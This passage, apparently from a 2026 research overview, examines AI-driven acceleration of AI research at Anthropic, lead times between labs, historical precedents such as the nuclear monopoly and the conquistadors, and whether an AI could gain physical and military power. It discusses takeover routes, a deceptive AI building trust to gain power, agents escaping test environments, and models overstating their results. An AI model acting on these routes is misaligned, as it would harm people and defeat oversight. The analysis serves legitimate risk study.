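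The result is lower still if some of the new code is wordy or has little value. In a METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task, although the plausible range was wide. AI also makes it easier to write code that nobody would have written by hand, and Kwa thinks such code might be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. One of his colleagues suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of the new code might have very little value. The table applies Kwa's two steps to each case.

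| Case | Rise in useful code | Rise in researchers' speed | Rise in speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times the code, all useful | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 8 times the code, 1.8 times as wordy | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 8 times the code, 1.5 times as wordy, half nearly worthless | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 45 times the code, all useful | 45 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| 45 times the code, 1.5 times as wordy, half nearly worthless | 15 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

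Kwa nevertheless thinks that AI had probably more than doubled researchers' speed by the second quarter of 2026. Researchers used to spend half their day coding. If code were useful only in a fixed proportion to other work, then even if coding took no time at all, they could do only twice as much other work and would need only twice as much code. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so either extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, or Anthropic's staff write a lot of code that hardly matters.

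In informal polls in October, the staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its own research shows that such estimates can be wrong. In a trial in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) later found signs of a real speed-up, but probably underestimated it because 30% to 50% of the developers had withheld some tasks from the study that they did not want to do without AI.

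In April, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the figure at about 1.55x, with low confidence.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but much less certain about the 80% estimate. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic said in April that the advances it could identify behind Mythos Preview came from human research. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI.

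According to Brinsa, one of the researchers interviewed said that programming a single idea used to take a day or more, so some experiments never happened. With AI, people try many more ideas.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much credit for the speedup. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for the tests. This is separate from the computing power used to train the final models, which METR ruled out as a cause. In Greenblatt's formula, researchers who work four times as fast make progress four times as fast if they also have four times as much computing power, but only 2.1 times as fast without the extra computing power. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the speedup once the extra computing power is counted separately.

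Anthropic may have bought that computing power only because AI made it worth having, so AI could still be the indirect cause. But if the speed-up also needs more chips, the growth of the chip supply would limit how fast an intelligence explosion could go.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, draws a more alarming conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from larger training runs. If each used to contribute half, and training runs keep growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If labour and computing power matter equally in software research, and only labour speeds up, the pace of software progress rises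 with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work nine times as fast.

Cotra's own range is four to nine. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. This is close to the staff's estimate of twelve, but the match is weak evidence because her range is wide and the polls are unreliable. Researchers would also need a smaller speed-up if Tadepalli is right that they had more computing power for experiments.

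*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If true, this weakens the sceptics' argument that a shortage of computing power will stop self-improvement almost as soon as it starts. In the growth model with an elasticity of 0.5, for instance, no amount of extra labour could make software research more than twice as fast. Cotra's calculation implies that this research is already two to three times as fast, though extra computing power could explain part of the increase. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check how strong the evidence is.

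### Anthropic's threshold and its August report

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

Anthropic said in its public August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two"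 would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also criticised the previous report, from February, for relying on a small staff survey, counting a missing answer as a "no", and overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

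Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it had not observed such an effect from current ones.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number. The delay before the public found out is more important, because Christiano expects a slow takeoff to give people a warning and time to respond. The pace had roughly doubled, and the public learned of it about three months after the company had written in private that a doubling was plausible.

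### What AI cannot yet do alone

AI's results are much less impressive when it has to do research by itself. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Two models that had never seen the human method failed after spending thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

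In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting studies.

These failures are compatible with a doubled pace at Anthropic, because the two experiments tested AI without human researchers, whereas METR measured people and AI working together. An agent that can program any experiment but cannot tell which ones are worth running is still very useful to a researcher who can. METR also found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

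The experiments are small, however. Epoch AI tested one training method, Kirgis and colleagues tested only two questions, and the agents had far less computing power than a frontier developer has. Anthropic's researchers also use unreleased models. A failure in July or October is therefore weak evidence about what the best AI will do a year later. But the results do count against the claim that AI is already improving itself without people. As long as people have to choose the research directions, they limit the speed of the whole process.

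### A doubled pace and the gap between rivals

Newport dismisses self-improving AI as a trope of futurists. The measurements make this view hard to defend, because AI already does a large part of the work of building better AI and has probably sped up progress at one leading company. Sceptics who say only that the process will be gradual have a stronger case. Doubling the pace of progress cuts a year's progress to six months, but making ten years of progress in one month would require 120 times the old pace.

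The pace could keep rising. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But METR's public data show a change from one rate of growth to a faster one. An explosion would require the rate to keep increasing, and a year of scores from one company is too little to show whether that is happening. The same data would also fit a software speed-up that levels off at two or three times the old pace.

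The assessment also gives little evidence about whether Anthropic will pull ahead of its rivals. If Anthropic has doubled its pace and they have not, its advantage grows each year by what used to be a year's progress. If they have doubled their pace too, a company that is six months ahead stays six months ahead, although those six months now contain twice as much progress. No outside group has published a similar study of the other frontier developers, so nobody can say which case is closer to the truth.

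Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the missing details could help competitors go faster. This is weak evidence that Anthropic has some methods its competitors lack but could copy if they learned about them.

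## How far ahead do leaders get? Evidence from AI companies and from history

Few outsiders have seen inside an AI company as METR did at Anthropic, but anyone can test released models, and these tests roughly measure how far ahead the leaders are. The historical record is longer and includes a few cases in which a country or a small army had a large lead and tried to use it.

### Measured gaps in 2026

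Cotra (2026) writes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Their scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index were also close in late May 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2. Each score's uncertainty range is more than ten points wide, so the index cannot reliably rank the three. All three companies have since released newer models. In Artificial Analysis' November comparison, Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places, and each led in some skills.

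The gap between these companies and the makers of open-weight models is larger. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download and run it. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models. The leading American companies sell access to their best models but keep the weights secret.

To measure this gap, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day from January to late May 2026 and found the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The test is lenient, because an open model counts as level if it scores higher in as few as 5% of simulated comparisons. If the open model must have the higher actual score, the lag is six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored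 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier.

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), have run their own tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists further results from the autumn.

| Tester | What the test covered | Date (2026) | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
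| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | April | about 8 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | July | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | October | 6 to 7 months |

These results show no clear trend. In cybersecurity, the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for earlier open models. On Epoch AI's general index, it had widened slightly from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025. Some of the newer open models can compete for paying customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. However, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi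 K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on a test in July, put Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models.

The true gap is probably larger than public tests show. Developers can train their models for well-known tests, and makers of open models seem to do this more. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Part of this difference may come from software faults at the outside companies that host open models for private testing, which can make a model look worse than it is.

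Companies also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, for safety or profit. Public rankings cannot include these models, which their developers may already be using to build the next ones.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes two ways to measure a lag in months. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has today. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. The two gaps are equal only if the leader and follower improve at the same speed. If a follower is four months behind by the backward measure, and the leader improved twice as fast as the follower during those months, the follower will need eight months at the same pace to get to where the leader is now. All the lags in the table are backward-looking, so they would be slow to reveal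 that a leader was pulling away.

### How followers stay close

Followers have kept up with much less computing power than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which examines how companies with less computing power compete.

Rivals can catch up by copying the leader's methods, and they work harder to reproduce a result once they know it is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies produced similar models within months, some with several times less training compute.

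Copying methods favours followers less than it might seem to, because leaders also read their rivals' papers and hire researchers from universities and poorer companies. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, during which the leader would make further progress. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use far more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not replaced their own research.

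A follower can also train its model on a better model's answers, which people in the industry loosely call distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. The method needs little data. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens, or pieces of words, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

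Distillation works less well when the student is much smaller than the teacher. On a difficult mathematics contest, R1 scored 80%. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, but one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. Distilled models may also do well on tests but badly elsewhere. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs several-fold, which is useful but probably not enough to make up for a tenfold shortage.

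Computing power may therefore decide how long the followers can stay close to the leaders. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may actually be widening. If AI does more of the research, the company with the most chips can also run the most AI researchers, so a constant difference in chips could produce a growing difference in ability. But Chinese companies can smuggle or rent chips, and China may eventually learn to make better ones.

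### When three months becomes a large lead

Until now, a lead of a few months has meant slightly better answers. Cotra argues that this could change when AI greatly speeds up AI research, because the same lead would then amount to much more progress. The table shows how much progress a lead of one or three months would amount to at different speeds.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage if the lead is 3 months | Leader's advantage if the lead is 1 month |
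|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.06 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 1.12 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 1.26 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 2 times |
| 2 weeks | about 64 times | about 4 times |

Cotra sees a "good chance" that a company with a few months' lead when AI becomes as good as people at AI research will quickly build AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's. Other AIs might then be unable to defend against it. If the leading AI were Claude, for example, people might have to rely on Claude itself for protection from it. The company might sell its system to the army and police, who would then depend on it. If the company instead kept the system to itself, Cotra finds it plausible that it could rapidly develop weapons that threaten the American military, though this depends on how fast AI improves.

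Her argument works only if the lead remains three months long while progress speeds up. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, once made the same assumption and then changed his mind. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) thought that at several points in the past three centuries, a great power with technology thirty years ahead of everyone else's could have conquered the world. Germany in 1939, for example, would probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the industrial era, a lead of four months to three years would be worth as much as thirty years was then. Companies sometimes have leads of this length, so Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, even in a slow takeoff.

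In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose that capability doubles with every 60 new ideas and that two developers each gain 10 ideas a month. The leader has 30 ideas that the follower lacks, so it is three months ahead and 1.4 times as capable. Now both speed up to 60 ideas a month:

- If all the new ideas are public, the leader still has only 30 extra ideas. It is still 1.4 times as capable, but its lead has shrunk to two weeks.
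- If both keep all their ideas secret, the leader stays three months ahead. Three months now contain 180 ideas, which make it eight times as capable.

Kokotajlo compares the second case to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car remains three seconds behind. Public ideas are like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90% of the acceleration, the distance between the cars grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks.

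Cotra's conclusion therefore depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from work that nobody else can see. Kokotajlo suggests that a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a multi-year takeoff. This number is a guess, but it is more useful to watch than a lead in months. Cotra would like to require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that rivals could use it for their own research. But she notes that keeping several companies level gives the leader less time to make its AI safe.

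Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that even secret ideas would probably not produce a long lead. They imagine AI passing through many levels of ability and doubt that any single step would allow its owner to defeat a rival one step below. To defeat rivals at level 15, a developer might need to reach level 30. Rivals could prevent such a lead by stealing the developer's model. Experts generally rate AI companies' security at 2 or 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means that a company can keep out a determined and well-funded state. Reaching 4 or 5 would take much longer than a few months. A state that feared falling too far behind could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

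Stealing a model removes the leader's advantage only briefly. A thief with fewer chips can run fewer copies, and the leader keeps improving its own version. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a thief needs the skill to run and improve what it steals, and that AI might make companies much harder to break into. Their argument gives a reason to think a long lead is less likely where several strong states are watching one another, but it is weaker if the leader improves its model a lot in the weeks between thefts.

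They also make an argument that applies only to countries. An intelligence explosion would increase the risk that people lose control of AI, and a country that lost control of its AI would have no decisive advantage. This is a good reason for governments not to race, but it hardly supports scepticism about AI takeover, because the AI itself would then have the advantage.

### Sudden jumps in past technologies

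A developer could also get far ahead through a single breakthrough. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for such jumps in the history of technology.

The researchers measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose the record output for a type of machine was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine produces 800, that is a hundred years of progress in five, so the jump came 95 years early. They counted jumps of at least ten years, classed those of at least a hundred years as large, and judged whether each jump clearly departed from the earlier trend.

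They examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridges to chess programs. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had a large one. The 88 jumps, 39 of them large, came from 63 separate events. Only ten events produced a large jump that clearly broke with the past. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures overstate how common jumps are in technology as a whole.

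The results depend a good deal on what one measures. Sixteen trends concerned a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size or a building's height, and these had 73 of the 88 jumps. Six trends measured how well a product did its job, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, and these had two jumps, neither large. Someone determined to build a very tall tower can do so, as Gustave Eiffel did, without making buildings much more useful. Power over the rest of the world is more like doing a job well than like height, so this difference favours the sceptics, although six trends are a small sample. The number of jumps also depends on the shape one assumes for the earlier trend. The Royal Navy's largest ships made 11 jumps in tonnage if one expects steady or exponential growth, but none if one expects growth to accelerate.

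The researchers found little sign of sudden jumps in the AI cases they studied. Chess programs never jumped ahead by ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. Neither did image recognition in 2012, when AlexNet, the large neural network that transformed the field, won the main competition, though the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with. The study supports Christiano's view that sudden jumps are unusual. It is less relevant to an intelligence explosion, because neither chess programs nor AlexNet could do AI research, and because an explosion could carry one developer far ahead through a long series of ordinary steps.

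### The American nuclear monopoly

Nuclear weapons were one of the largest jumps in the study. They increased the energy an explosive could release for its weight by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

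American leaders did not conquer the world in those years, or even get their way in every dispute. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. In 1948 it blockaded West Berlin, although it had no atomic bomb.

One explanation is that the advantage was not decisive. The United States had only a handful of bombs at first, and its bombers mostly needed overseas bases to reach Soviet cities. The Soviet army was still in the middle of Europe, and bombs could destroy a city but not occupy or govern a country. Consistent with this, AI Impacts found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons made explosives more cost-effective. The bomb hugely improved one quality of a weapon, but early on it added much less to a state's overall power.

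Another explanation is that Americans did not want to conquer the world. They had just finished a long war, their government answered to voters, and many of them would have thought an unprovoked attack monstrous. Both explanations are probably partly true, though a single case cannot show how much each one mattered. The difference matters for AI because a misaligned AI with a similar lead would face something like the same practical obstacles but might not share the moral objections.

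The American nuclear monopoly is better evidence about how long a lead lasts. Spies inside the Manhattan Project gave the Soviet Union detailed designs, but Kokotajlo points out that it still needed four more years to build a bomb. It had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. A country that stole an AI model would have a working product instead of a design, but it would still need the chips to run it. Four years is also a very long time if AI capability doubles every few months.

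### Slow changes in military power

Electricity may be a better comparison for AI than the atomic bomb, which was a weapon from the beginning, because people found uses for electricity throughout the economy. Economists call such an invention a general-purpose technology. In *Engines of Power* (2021), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe use the history of electricity to examine how these technologies change military power.

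In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's summary, a country is unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. Armies gain from a new general-purpose technology, but their strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Factories have to make those weapons, and robots have improved more slowly than software. Electricity also changed warfare slowly. Armies were using the telegraph in the 1850s, but radar and tanks with radios did not shape battles until the Second World War. An inventor can have the right idea long before it brings any power, as Engelbart did with his computer tools.

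No country kept the naval advantage of iron-hulled steamships for long, even though, as Kokotajlo notes, their introduction made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. France launched the first ocean-going armoured warship in 1859, and Britain launched a more powerful one the next year. A particular weapon can change the balance of power quickly if navies already know how to use it, but that knowledge also means a rival can usually copy it.

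Electricity spread slowly partly because engineers had to learn new skills, officers had to give up old habits, and factory owners had to wait until it made sense to replace their machines. Sufficiently capable AI could remove some of these delays by designing the weapons, planning the factories and teaching the operators, but mining metal and pouring concrete would still take time. So the history of electricity is a good reason to doubt that a lead of a few months would bring military dominance, but a weaker reason to expect the change to take decades again.

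### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In the sixteenth century, several very small armies conquered far larger opponents. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that these conquests make a takeover by a small AI more plausible than people think, because the conquerors did not have an overwhelming advantage in technology.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Lakeman (2025) estimates in *Conquest of the Incas* that the Aztec empire had about 6 million people. Cortés entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest and took the emperor hostage. When the Spanish governor sent a larger force to arrest him, he defeated it and added the survivors to his army. He lost many men when the people of the capital then drove him out, but he came back in 1521 and took the city.

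Francisco Pizarro arrived in the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He invited the emperor to a meeting, ambushed him, and gave orders through him for months before killing him. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. He seized ports around the Indian Ocean to control its trade and had largely succeeded by 1513, even though some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

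Kokotajlo attributes these victories to somewhat better technology and to greater skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the invaders had gained from earlier conquests. They knew when they could break a promise and how to turn local rivals against one another. They won even though they fought among themselves and knew little about the places they were invading. He argues that an advantage like the one Cortés had over his opponents might be enough for an AI, which would not need miraculous weapons or the ability to persuade anyone of anything.

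Many historians would object that this leaves out the main cause. Alfred Crosby's *The Columbian Exchange* and the geographer Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* emphasise the diseases that Europeans brought to peoples who had no immunity. Smallpox probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, and Pizarro arrived several years later, just as the war over the succession was ending. In much of Africa, disease worked against Europeans, and they conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century.

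Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached Mexico only in 1520, with the force that came to arrest Cortés, and that it also killed Cortés's allies. The defenders of Tenochtitlan still fought hard in the final battle, and disease played no part in Afonso's victories. He accepts that disease helped by causing chaos, but thinks the lesson would then be that a small group with a moderate advantage can dominate a large region in a time of disruption.

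This reply works better for Mexico than for Peru. An epidemic that kills a ruler, his heir and much of the population breaks the chain of command as well as reducing the number of soldiers. If Peru is a special case, the argument depends more on Afonso, who captured ports rather than empires and had ships and reinforcements from a European kingdom.

Cortés's reliance on local allies is an even more serious problem for the idea that a tiny force can win alone. In the final attack on Tenochtitlan, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous warriors. The Tlaxcalans and others were fighting their own war against an empire they hated, and without them Cortés would probably have died in Mexico.

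Still, the precedent is not reassuring. The peoples of Mexico could have united against the Spanish, but many joined them because they feared a neighbour more. The Spanish later broke their treaties and ruled allies and enemies alike. Sceptics who expect rivals to unite against an aggressive AI have to explain why some rivals would not seek its help against the others.

Kokotajlo denies that he picked unusual cases, pointing out that three men from one small region conquered three separate parts of the world within a few decades. But he does not count the failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander whom Cortés defeated, landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred men, and only four members of the expedition are known to have survived. The three successes prove that such conquests are possible, but nobody can say how likely they were without a list of all the attempts.

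### When the technology itself can act

In all these cases, people decided what to do with the technology. They chose the targets for atomic bombs, and stolen bomb plans had no effect until engineers built a bomb from them. An AI agent can choose its own actions, so some of these precedents apply only to people who control AI, not to an AI that has escaped control.

The evidence on sudden jumps and measured gaps is useful in either case, because it concerns how quickly one developer can get ahead. Before a misaligned AI could dominate, someone would have to build one that no rival could match, and so far competitors have been able to come close to every company's models within months. The American example of restraint is much less useful, because it depended on what the leader wanted.

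The conquistadors resemble an AI agent more closely than a bomb does, because they could make plans, lie and change sides. But they could also live off the land and marry into local families, whereas an AI needs electricity and chips, which for now people provide. So their victories are better evidence that a weaker party can win through alliances than that it can survive when everyone turns against it.

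Stealing an AI also has different consequences from stealing a weapon design, because an AI can have goals. When Soviet spies copied the plans for the atomic bomb, the United States gained an armed rival. If spies copied a misaligned AI, the two countries would have equally capable systems, but those systems might have the same goals. The gap in test scores would close, even though a single AI was now working inside both countries.

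## Could an AI turn intelligence into control of the physical world?

An AI could be far ahead of every rival and still have no soldiers, factories or land. To take over, it would have to turn its lead into physical power, and some sceptics who accept every earlier step in the takeover scenario reject this one. No AI has ever tried to conquer a country, so the evidence comes from analyses of what a takeover would require and from the record of how long armies and industries take to change.

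### Does more intelligence bring more power?

The technology journalist Timothy Lee finds it entirely plausible that AI will improve itself until it surpasses people. But in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, he argues that controlling the world also takes workers, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of these. His example is Leo Szilard, the physicist who realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could produce a new kind of bomb. Szilard couldn't build one alone, so he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. The government spent billions of dollars developing the bomb, and President Truman decided how to use it. An AI that thought of a new weapon would need the same kind of help, and its helpers might keep the weapon for themselves.

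Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, traces human power to shared knowledge, as Hanson did in his debate with Yudkowsky. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary American of today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from overseas. He also benefits from banks, the internet and other means of cooperating with strangers. Someone twice as clever as Bob would earn more and buy a larger share of the same technology, but that technology would not be twice as good. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously intelligent scientist.

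This is a good reason to doubt that one AI slightly cleverer than any human could invent more than a whole society. But an AI doesn't have to work alone. Even Chan and colleagues' lowest figure for OpenAI's computers, 2 million AI researchers, is twenty times the workforce of the Manhattan Project. Grace herself thinks AIs would probably be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating. Her argument is therefore much weaker against an organisation made up of millions of copies of one system.

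Lee imagines a modern person sent back 100,000 years, who would starve or be killed by Neanderthals long before making a gun. An AI would be in a better position than this traveller because it would arrive in a world that already has mines, laboratories and delivery companies, which it could use if it had money or people trusted it.

Grace also argues that a hostile AI should be compared with people who have AI tools of their own. An AI that makes pictures is much faster than a human artist was in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022. If engineers and generals have tools as good as a hostile AI's own abilities, the AI's advantage in large, slow decisions may be small, because people have time to consult their tools. Humans would be at a greater disadvantage in a fast-moving conflict.

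This protection works only if the tools have no harmful goals of their own. Grace accepts that developers may be unable to train some tools without producing agents. If the general's adviser and the hostile AI were copies of the same model, the adviser would share the hostile AI's goals, and the general could not rely on its advice.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people can limit how much power an AI has, however capable it becomes. They suggest ordinary engineering measures such as monitoring, automatic shut-offs, and permissions that cover only what a system needs for its job. They also doubt that AI will outperform trained people at most real tasks by nearly as much as it does at chess. For example, they predict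 that it won't be much better at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody would let an AI make important decisions before it had proved reliable in minor ones. A careless or absurdly literal AI would fail this test early, but a deceptive one might pass by doing minor jobs well to gain more power later. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can solve. If they are wrong, a good record would help a deceptive AI gain power.

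### How quickly can anyone build something new?

An AI that wanted its own weapons or factories would need to build them, and large projects are slow. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first designs to large-scale production. The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Engineers spend much of this time testing prototypes, waiting for parts and learning from mistakes, so faster thinking would shorten only some of it. Even a brilliant scientist also has to wait for experiments, as in Luuk's simulation.

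*Contra EY*, a 2022 reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, responds to his scenario in which an AI designs microscopic machines and tricks people into making the first ones. The essay distinguishes projects that build on earlier work from entirely new ones. Moderna made its first batch of COVID-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but the technology behind it had been in development for decades. Submarines were entirely new, and took 63 years to get from an early working model in 1800 to one that could sink a warship. Yudkowsky's machines would also be entirely new, and until they worked, the AI would need people to carry out every test.

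An AI that seized existing factories would still need people to run them. *Contra EY* quotes a commenter who points out that no factory on Earth is fully autonomous. Even in highly automated ones, people bring in raw materials, adjust the machines for each new product and finish the assembly. A chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to make, even in an existing factory. Each factory also depends on a long supply chain. Even a pencil requires loggers, miners, sailors and power stations. The essay predicts that an AI would need at least thirty years before robots could do all this for it.

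The thirty-year figure is a guess, and the historical cases behind it are poor guides. Inventors of early submarines had little money, and for much of those 63 years hardly anyone worked on the problem. The atomic bomb, which a rich government wanted urgently, took about six years from Szilard's idea. An AI would also inherit everything people have already learned, as Moderna did.

The point about factories is stronger because it doesn't depend on how clever the AI is. At present, any AI that fought humanity would be fighting the people who keep its computers running. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* makes the same point, although it presents the danger as serious. It suggests that humanoid robots could operate machines designed for people, so the AI would not need exotic inventions. But it also says the AI would be most vulnerable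 to attack while building up its robots.

### Three routes to military power

Jake Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, gives the most detailed sceptical account of the military problem. He is a former US Army aviation officer who now works at GovAI, and he wrote the essay in October after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked companies. Steckler finds these incidents worrying but doubts that they are early signs of an AI that will overthrow governments by force. The AI would have to want to do so, it would have to be able to defeat or deter armies, and people would have to be careless enough to let it. He thinks it would need some combination of three approaches:

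- **Take over existing weapons.** In the most common version, the AI gains control of drones and other systems that the armed forces built and then allowed AI to run.
- **Build its own weapons.** It could construct automated factories, take over existing ones or persuade people to do the manufacturing.
- **Stop armies from fighting.** It could threaten or persuade leaders to order their forces to stand down, or control something so dangerous that nobody dared to resist.

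The main obstacle to the first approach is the equipment itself. The US military has over 2 million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of aircraft and tanks, and hundreds of warships. The aircraft, tanks and warships are generally behind physical security, need people to operate them and aren't connected to the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most of today's "AI-enabled" drones have human pilots and use narrow AI, and people still have to switch them on or launch them.

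Before an AI could take over the arsenal, the military would have to replace much of its equipment with machines that don't yet exist. Steckler expects this to be slow. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, thirty years after machine guns had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, in its nuclear command system until 2019.

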